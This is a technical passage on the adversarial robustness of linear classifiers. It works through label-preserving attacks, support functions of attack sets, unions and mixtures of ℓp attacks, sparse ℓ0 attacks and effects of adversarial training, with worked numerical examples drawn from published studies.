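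For other norms, the foot of the perpendicular is generally not the nearest point. Let w⋆ = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1). The part of w perpendicular to w⋆ is (−0.2, 0.4), which has ℓ1 norm 0.6. The point (1, 0.5) on the line spanned by w⋆ is closer, at ℓ1 distance 0.5 from w.

| Attack norm | ‖w‖_q* | Dual norm of the perpendicular part | dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
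| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Suppose the learned score is x₁ + x₂, the true score is 2x₁ + x₂, and a consistent perturbation is one that leaves the true score unchanged. Removing the component of the learned weights along the true weights leaves (−0.2, 0.4), which has ℓ1 norm 0.6. However, a consistent ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can't lower the learned score by 0.6ε. It would have to move both coordinates by ε in opposite directions, which changes the true score by ε. The best consistent perturbation is ε(0.5, −1), which lowers the learned score by 0.5ε. With ε = 1, this attack moves the input (1, −0.6) to (1.5, −1.6), so the learned score falls from 0.4 to −0.1 while the true score stays at 1.4. A consistent ℓ2 attack with the same budget also succeeds, but an ℓ1 attack needs a budget of 1.2.

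### How often does a consistent attack exist?

If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, the learned score w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation √(w·Σw). The probability that a random input has a consistent attack is therefore

2Φ( ε × dist / √(w·Σw) ) − 1.

At a fixed ε, this probability never falls as q rises, because the slices are nested, as the balls are. Vilucchio and colleagues also find that it grows with the number of features d. They give each feature a variance of 1/d, so a typical input has length 1. When the cosine of θ is 0.5 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.1, the probability is 22% with 10 features, 61% with 100 and 99% with 1,000.

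That growth under ℓ2 comes from how the inputs are scaled. If each feature has unit variance instead, the ℓ2 probability at a fixed budget depends only on θ. The ℓ∞ probability still grows with d when the weights are dense, because under ℓ∞ dist is an ℓ1 distance, which then grows like √d relative to ‖w‖₂.

Adversarial risk also depends on the covariance of the inputs. If a classifier's misaligned part lies in directions where the inputs vary little, its scores are less spread out, so more inputs lie within the adversary's reach. In one example, with 1,024 features and variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, an adversary needs about 20% less budget against such a classifier than against one whose misaligned part lies in high-variance directions.

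### The same risk at a smaller budget

Let ρ = dist/‖w‖_q*, a number between 0 and 1. A consistent attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ρε‖w‖_q*, exactly as much as an ordinary attack with budget ρε. Vilucchio and colleagues define the consistent robust error as the probability that the classifier is wrong about an example either before or after a consistent attack. Hence

consistent robust error at ε = adversarial risk at ρε.

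For a fixed classifier, the consistent robust error at budget ε equals the adversarial risk at the smaller budget ρε. In the Gaussian teacher model without label noise, the adversarial risk at ρε is at least ρ times the adversarial risk at ε, so the same lower bound holds for the consistent robust error at ε.

ρ differs between classifiers, so their ranking can change. In the earlier mixture with μ = (2, 0.2, …, 0.2), the odds of the two labels depend only on μ·x, so μ·x can serve as the true score. The table gives accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3.

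| Classifier | ρ | Any perturbation | μ·x unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first coordinate only | 1 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| B: weights equal to μ | 0 | 69.3% | 99.8% |
| C: equal weights | 0.09 | 20.6% | 97.2% |

A is the best possible classifier against ordinary attacks of this size but the worst of the three against consistent ones. In a consistent attack, the adversary lowers the strong first feature by 0.3 and raises each weak feature by about 0.03. This leaves the true score, μ·x, unchanged but lowers A's score, because A ignores the weak features. The relevant column depends on who decides the true class. If people judge it by the strong feature alone, μ·x is the wrong true score and A remains the safest choice.

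### Learned classifiers

When a classifier is trained on n Gaussian examples in the teacher model, with ℓ2 adversarial training and an ℓ2 penalty, its weights behave like a multiple of w⋆ plus independent Gaussian noise. In the limit of large n and d, ρ then equals sin θ for every attack norm with q above 1.

Vilucchio and colleagues found that adversarial risk and consistent robust error both fall steadily as the sample ratio α = n/d rises. The two start from the same value because a classifier trained on very few examples is almost perpendicular to w⋆ and ρ is close to 1. The consistent robust error then falls faster because more data improves the margins and also reduces ρ.

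When α is finite and the true weights can take any value, even the best possible learner leaves some angle between w and w⋆, so some inputs always have consistent attacks. If the true weights are sparse or can take only a few values, a learner with enough data may recover them exactly.

### What extra features do

Vilucchio and colleagues use a latent-variable model to study learners with more parameters than they need. A list z of d hidden variables determines the label through w⋆·z, but the learner sees p noisy features. If p is at least d, then d of the features are the hidden variables plus noise, and the other p − d are pure noise. The adversary changes the hidden variables without changing w⋆·z. These changes don't affect the pure-noise features, so the adversary can't exploit the learner's weights on them, though those weights do make the learned score noisier.

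More training data reduced every measured error, and the best number of features depended on the amount of data. As p/n rose, the adversarial risk stayed roughly constant or increased slightly. The consistent boundary error, which counts only examples that the classifier gets right before a consistent attack, did the same. The consistent robust error fell, and it fell faster with more data.

These two consistent errors differ by the standard risk, so the standard risk must have fallen. The model contributes to this fall because its noise has variance 1/p per feature, so adding features also makes the informative ones less noisy. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of having more parameters.

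A neural network with one hidden layer, trained on data from the same model, showed the same trends as p rose from 1,000 to 16,000 with 1,000 hidden variables. On MNIST digits and pictures of shoes, labelled by a linear rule on random features of the images, the consistent boundary error again rose with p. The consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data.

Vilucchio and colleagues also derive formulas for the limit where p is far larger than n, and conclude that both consistent trends eventually reverse. The derivation appears to contain an error. Its formulas give a standard risk of 50% in that limit, meaning the classifier has learned nothing. But a very strong ℓ2 penalty leads to a classifier that averages the training examples, and this classifier has a standard risk of about 29% in the same limit when α = 1. The trends at moderate p don't depend on this calculation,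 and simulations support them.

### An unchanged score is stricter than an unchanged label

A consistent attack cannot change an input's true score, even if the label would stay the same, as when the score moves from 1.4 to 0.9. In the two-dimensional example above, an ℓ1 adversary needs a budget of 1.2 to flip the prediction without changing the true score. If it only has to preserve the true label, it needs just 0.4, which it spends lowering the second coordinate. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe their consistent errors as lower bounds on the vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, with ordinary adversarial risk as the upper bound. As a next step, they suggest allowing small changes in the true score.

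For ℓ2 attacks and noiseless labels, Shi and Ding's formula gives the exact answer if δ equals each example's distance from the true hyperplane. The table shows the results for Gaussian inputs with unit variance in each coordinate and ε = 0.5.

| Cosine of the angle between w and w⋆ | Standard risk | Risk with the true score unchanged | Risk with the true label unchanged | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
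| 0.8 | 20% | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 39% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |

At a cosine of 0.8, almost all of the ordinary adversarial risk comes from attacks that preserve the label, and the lower bound misses nine percentage points of it. The bound gets looser as the classifier improves. As the cosine approaches 1, the risk with an unchanged score goes to zero, but the risk with an unchanged label approaches about 25%. The adversary can push an example almost to the true hyperplane, where a tiny error in the direction of w is enough to flip the prediction, so only a classifier that matches w⋆ exactly is immune to these attacks.

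## What if the attack set is not a single ℓq ball?

Many adversaries face limits that no ℓq ball describes. A spammer may be able to add words but not delete them, a pixel can't become darker than black, and some attackers can choose between several kinds of change. For any attack set S, the support function takes the place of ε‖w‖_q*. It is the largest value of w·δ that the set allows:

h_S(w) = max over δ in S of w·δ.

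An example with label +1 is classified correctly under every perturbation in S if w·x + b is larger than h_S(−w), and one with label −1 is if −(w·x + b) is larger than h_S(w). If S contains −δ whenever it contains δ, then h_S(−w) equals h_S(w), and the robust margin is y(w·x + b) − h_S(w) for both labels. The two values can differ when S is one-sided, as with the earlier attacker who could add keywords to a PDF file but not remove them.

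### Gaps in the attack set

A linear classifier has the same adversarial risk under an attack set S as under its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of points in S. If δ is a weighted average of perturbations in S, then w·δ is the same weighted average of their dot products with w, so it can't exceed the largest of them. S and its hull therefore have the same support function, and the risk depends on the attack set only through that function.

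The largest loss of margin for a linear classifier depends only on the convex hull of the attack set, so considering only q ≥ 1 loses no generality. With q = 1/2 and radius 1, the allowed perturbations in two dimensions form a four-pointed star with its tips at distance 1 along the axes. The star lies inside the ℓ1 diamond of the same radius and shares its corners, so its convex hull is the diamond. The same holds in any dimension for every q between 0 and 1, so the largest loss of margin at radius ε is ε max|w_i|, as for an ℓ1 attack.

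A nonlinear classifier can resist every attack in the star and still fail against one in the diamond. For example, it might make errors only near (0.5, 0.5), which is in the diamond but not in the star. Attacks with q below 1, the subject of *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022), are therefore a separate problem only for nonlinear classifiers.

### Attacks that favour some features

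An adversary may find some features easier to change than others. One can model this with a weighted norm, √(δ·Aδ), where A is a positive definite matrix. The attack set is then an ellipsoid. To find its support function, substitute u = A^(1/2)δ, which turns the ellipsoid into an ℓ2 ball of radius ε and w·δ into (A^(−1/2)w)·u. The maximum is the ℓ2 result for the new weights:

h_S(w) = ε√(w·A⁻¹w).

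For w = (3, 4) and ε = 1, an ℓ2 attack can lower the margin by at most 5. If changes to the second feature count double, the attack set becomes δᵀAδ ≤ 1, where A is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and the maximum reduction in margin falls to √(9 + 16/4) ≈ 3.6.

Tanner and colleagues used such attacks to study which features a learner should defend. In their teacher model, a defence is the ellipsoid used in adversarial training, which can be made longer in the directions to be protected. When all features are of one type, adversarial training changes both standard and adversarial risk by at most a constant divided by the sample ratio α, so the choice of training budget hardly matters when data are plentiful.

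With several types of feature, the defence does matter. If feature i has variance ψ_i and the defence ellipsoid has squared half-width proportional to Δ_i in that direction, their equations give, for plentiful data, weights proportional to

w⋆_i / (1 + cΔ_i/ψ_i),

where w⋆ holds the true weights and c grows with the training budget. Suppose the defence is uniform, with every Δ_i equal to 1, and c is 0.1. A feature with variance 1 then loses 9% of its weight, while one with variance 0.1 loses half. A uniform defence thus already concentrates on the features that are easiest to attack, and Tanner and colleagues found that it works well in their model. It was also effective on two image datasets. Protecting the weak features still more lowered boundary error further but raised standard risk, so adversarial risk could go either way.

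The direction of the attack also determines whether removing boundary error lowers accuracy. When the attack was strongest in directions roughly perpendicular to w⋆, a large enough training budget removed the boundary error without harming accuracy, because accurate classification doesn't depend on those directions. When it was strongest along w⋆, there was a trade-off between boundary error and accuracy, and a single training budget gave the lowest adversarial risk.

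Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) studied which regulariser suits an ellipsoidal attack. They consider penalties of the form w·Bw, where B has the same axes as A. If a_i and b_i are the two matrices' values along axis i, the attack adds at most

(εW / (2√n)) × max over i of 1/√(a_i b_i)

to the Rademacher complexity, where W limits √(w·Bw). Suppose the adversary can move one feature ten times as far as the others, so its a_i is 0.01 and the rest are 1. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty then gives a factor of 10. The dual penalty, B = A⁻¹, penalises that feature's squared weight 100 times as heavily and reduces the factor to 1.

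As with ℓq attacks, the factor alone doesn't settle the choice, but the dual penalty also did best in their simulations, and its lead grew with the budget. (The paper's theorem on the limiting errors prints A where the dual norm requires A⁻¹.)

### An adversary who can choose the norm

Suppose the adversary can use either an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε₂ or an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε_∞, and picks the more damaging one for each input. The attack set is the union of two balls, and its support function at w is the larger of ε₂‖w‖₂ and ε_∞‖w‖₁, neither of which depends on the input. If ε_∞‖w‖₁ is larger, every example with a margin small enough for the ℓ2 attack to succeed is also vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attack. The risk under the union is therefore the larger of the two risks. The same argument works for any number of norms.

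The best classifier against a union of attacks can still do worse than the best classifier against each attack alone. The table uses the earlier mixture with μ = (2, 0.2, …, 0.2), and the adversary can choose between an ℓ1 budget of 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Classifier | Accuracy under ℓ1 | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first coordinate only | 84.1% | 95.5% | 84.1% |
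| B: weights equal to μ | 98.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| C: equal weights | 98.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Best linear classifier against both | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The last row comes from applying the distance-to-ball theorem to the convex hull of the two balls. Subtracting the hull's nearest point from μ gives weights of 1.39 on the first feature and 0.033 on each of the others. With these weights, either attack lowers the margin by 1.39. A learner facing only one attack could reach 98.7% under ℓ1 or 95.5% under ℓ∞, so the result for guarding against both is about three percentage points lower than for ℓ∞, the harder attack, alone.

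Tramèr and Boneh measured this loss of robustness in neural networks in 2019. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against only the ℓ∞ attack reached 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and one trained against only the ℓ1 attack reached 66.2% under that one. If a single network matched both accuracies, and every image it misclassified under ℓ∞ was also misclassified under ℓ1, its accuracy under the union would be 66.2%. Their best network trained on both attacks reached 61.1%. Its average accuracy over the two attacks was only slightly higher, at 64.1%, so it classified most images either correctly under both attacks or incorrectly under both. The shortfall came mainly from lower accuracy under each attack, as in the linear example.

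Results were worse on MNIST, where a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together classified only about half of the digits correctly under the union of the three. This was partly because its first layer learned to ignore pixels below a brightness threshold. Small changes to a blank pixel then have no effect, so the gradient gives no information about which pixels to change. Training with gradient-based attacks made the network look robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, but attacks that don't use gradients still succeeded.

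Later work still finds conflicts between attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and measures how training a CIFAR-10 network against one changes its robustness to another. The changes sum to −0.355, so the losses outweigh the gains. *Generalist++* (2025) lists several remedies tried by other researchers, such as picking the training norm at random.

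### Mixing two attacks

An adversary could also combine attacks, for example by using 40% of an ℓ1 budget and 60% of an ℓ∞ budget on the same input. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this doesn't help against a linear classifier, because each mixed perturbation is a weighted average of one point from each ball and so lies in the convex hull of the union. Against their CIFAR-10 network, mixing helped only slightly, lowering accuracy from 61.1% under the union to 58.0%.

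A mixed attack can make a nonlinear classifier no better than guessing, even if the classifier does better under the union. Tramèr and Boneh return to the model with one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and d weak ones, now with means of ±2/√d. The adversary has an ℓ1 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 3/√d. A classifier that combines the sign of the strong feature with a weighted sum of the weak ones has a risk of at most 35% under the union, because even a huge change to the strong feature has a limited effect. But a mixed attack can use a third of the ℓ1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to shift the weak features' means to zero. The altered input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier has a risk of at least 50%. Mixing makes no difference to linear classifiers, so their risk is also at least 50% under the union.

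Rotations are different because rotating an image by half the angle doesn't produce half the pixel changes. A small rotation combined with ℓ∞ noise therefore need not be an average of a full rotation and full noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such combinations can be stronger than the union even against linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, these combinations reduced a network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

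### What two guarantees imply about other norms

The hull also gives guarantees for untested norms. Suppose a linear classifier's margin on an example exceeds both ε₁‖w‖_∞ and ε_∞‖w‖₁, so that neither ℓ1 attacks of size ε₁ nor ℓ∞ attacks of size ε_∞ can cause a misclassification. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁‖w‖_∞, the margin also exceeds √(ε₁ε_∞) ‖w‖₂, so no ℓ2 attack of size √(ε₁ε_∞) can cause one either.

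Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculated the exact radius for every norm. Let k be the whole part of ε₁/ε_∞ and a the fractional part. The largest ℓq ball inside the hull has radius

ε₁ / (k + a^q*)^(1/q*).

With 784 pixels, a linear classifier that is robust to ℓ1 perturbations up to 10 and ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.3 is also robust to ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.74. For an arbitrary classifier, the same two guarantees imply robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.46, because it might err at points outside both balls. Adding pixels shrinks this smaller radius but doesn't change the linear classifier's.

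Croce and Hein applied the result to piecewise-linear networks by training them to enlarge the linear regions around the training images. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses the same geometry to justify adversarial training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks without a separate ℓ2 attack.

### Unlimited changes to a few coordinates

An ℓ0 attack changes at most k coordinates, each by any amount. Changing one coordinate with a non-zero weight can move a linear classifier's score arbitrarily far, so the support function is infinite and adversarial risk is 100%. The only exception is a classifier with all weights at zero, which has a risk of 50% when the classes are equally common. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that changing a single coordinate can also cause large errors in transformers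 in the worst case.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, repair the linear rule by truncating its score. Their classifier discards the k largest and k smallest products w_i x_i and adds up the rest. Suppose the products are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, which add up to 2.5. An adversary who changes one of them to −1,000 makes the ordinary score very negative. With k = 1, the truncated score is 1.9 before the attack, and no single change can bring it below 1.1. In general, if an attack changes at most k products, the truncated score after it differs from the ordinary score before it by at most 8k times the largest absolute value among the original products.

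This bound is loose when one feature dominates, so the classifier first drops the strongest features if the adversary could exploit them. In one example from the paper, the first entry of μ is d^(−1/3) and the others are about d^(−1/2). Dropping the first feature raises the number of coordinate changes the classifier can withstand from about d^(1/3) to about d^(1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors.

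No classifier can do much better, as the following attack shows when μ has d equal entries of 1/√d and the noise has unit variance. The adversary leaves alone every coordinate whose sign already favours the wrong class. It keeps each of the others with a probability equal to the wrong class's density at that value divided by the right class's density, and otherwise replaces it with a random number. After the attack, each coordinate has the same distribution for both classes, so the input contains no information about the label. The chance of changing a given coordinate is about 0.80/√d, so the attack changes about 0.80√d coordinates on average, or about 80 when there are 10,000 features.

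Delgosha and colleagues prove that the transition occurs near √d. Well below that threshold, the lowest adversarial risk approaches the lowest standard risk, which is 16% here. Well above it, the lowest adversarial risk approaches 50%. However, their guarantee is informative only when the number of features is very large. Even with a million features, one of its error terms is 19 percentage points, which is more than the standard risk.

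### Limits on the range of each feature

A linear rule can survive changes to at most k of the d coordinates if each change is at most c in size. The largest loss of margin is c times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. This equals the largest loss under an ℓ1 attack of size c when k = 1, and under an ℓ∞ attack of size c when k = d.

Pixels impose such a limit because the altered brightness must stay between 0 and 1, so the room for change depends on the input. Under an ℓ∞ attack, coordinate i can move in the harmful direction by ε or by the distance to the end of its range, whichever is smaller. An ℓ1 adversary does best by moving the coordinate with the largest weight until it reaches the end of its range, then the next largest, and so on. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 attack on networks likewise skips pixels with no room left. The formula ε‖w‖_q* leaves out these limits, so it can overstate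 the adversary's power but never understate it.

The nesting argument also fails, because which attack is stronger now depends on the input. Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = −0.8, and the adversary can use either an ℓ1 budget of 0.8 or an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Both examples in the table have label +1.

| Input | Margin | Largest loss under ℓ1 | Largest loss under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
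| (0.6, 0.5) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Only the ℓ1 attack succeeds on the first example, because that example's second pixel is already black. Only the ℓ∞ attack succeeds on the second example. If the two examples are equally common, the adversarial risk is 50% under either attack alone and 100% under their union.

### Attacks along the signal

The label-preserving attacks in the previous section leave the true score unchanged. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) study the opposite case, where the adversary can only move an input along the true direction. A sticker over part of a traffic sign similarly hides some of the evidence without changing what the sign means.

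In this linear model, the first feature equals ys, where s is a fixed strength, and the other d − 1 features are pure noise. The adversary may change the first feature by up to ε, which is less than s, so the true label never changes. The support function of this attack set is ε|w₁|. A classifier that uses only the first feature is perfect under every such attack, but the learner has fewer examples than noise features and can't identify that classifier.

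Training with a budget of ε_train has the same effect as moving every training example closer to the true boundary, which leaves a signal of s − ε_train. Let γ be the largest margin that the noise features alone could give on the training set. The maximum-margin classifier divides its weight between the signal and the noise in the ratio (s − ε_train) to γ, so a larger training budget makes it rely more on noise. With unit noise, the adversarial risk at a test budget of ε_test is

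Φ( −(s − ε_test)(s − ε_train) / γ ),

which rises with ε_train whatever the test budget.

For example, take s = 6, 10,000 features and 50 training examples, which gives a γ of about 14.

| Training | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 26% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4.5 | 26% | 44% |

Adversarial training lowers the boundary error from about 26% to 17% but raises standard risk by more than that. The effect doesn't require an adversary who knows the true direction. Clarysse and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for small ℓ1 attacks, because the worst ℓ1 perturbation changes only the first feature, which has the largest weight.

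They found the same effect in image networks trained on few examples. The attacks covered part of a CIFAR-10 image with a 2 by 2 black square, or changed the lighting or blur of a bird picture. With 20 bird pictures, adversarial training increased the error under attack. It reduced the error when there were enough pictures, which meant 50 for motion blur and about 200 for changes in lighting.
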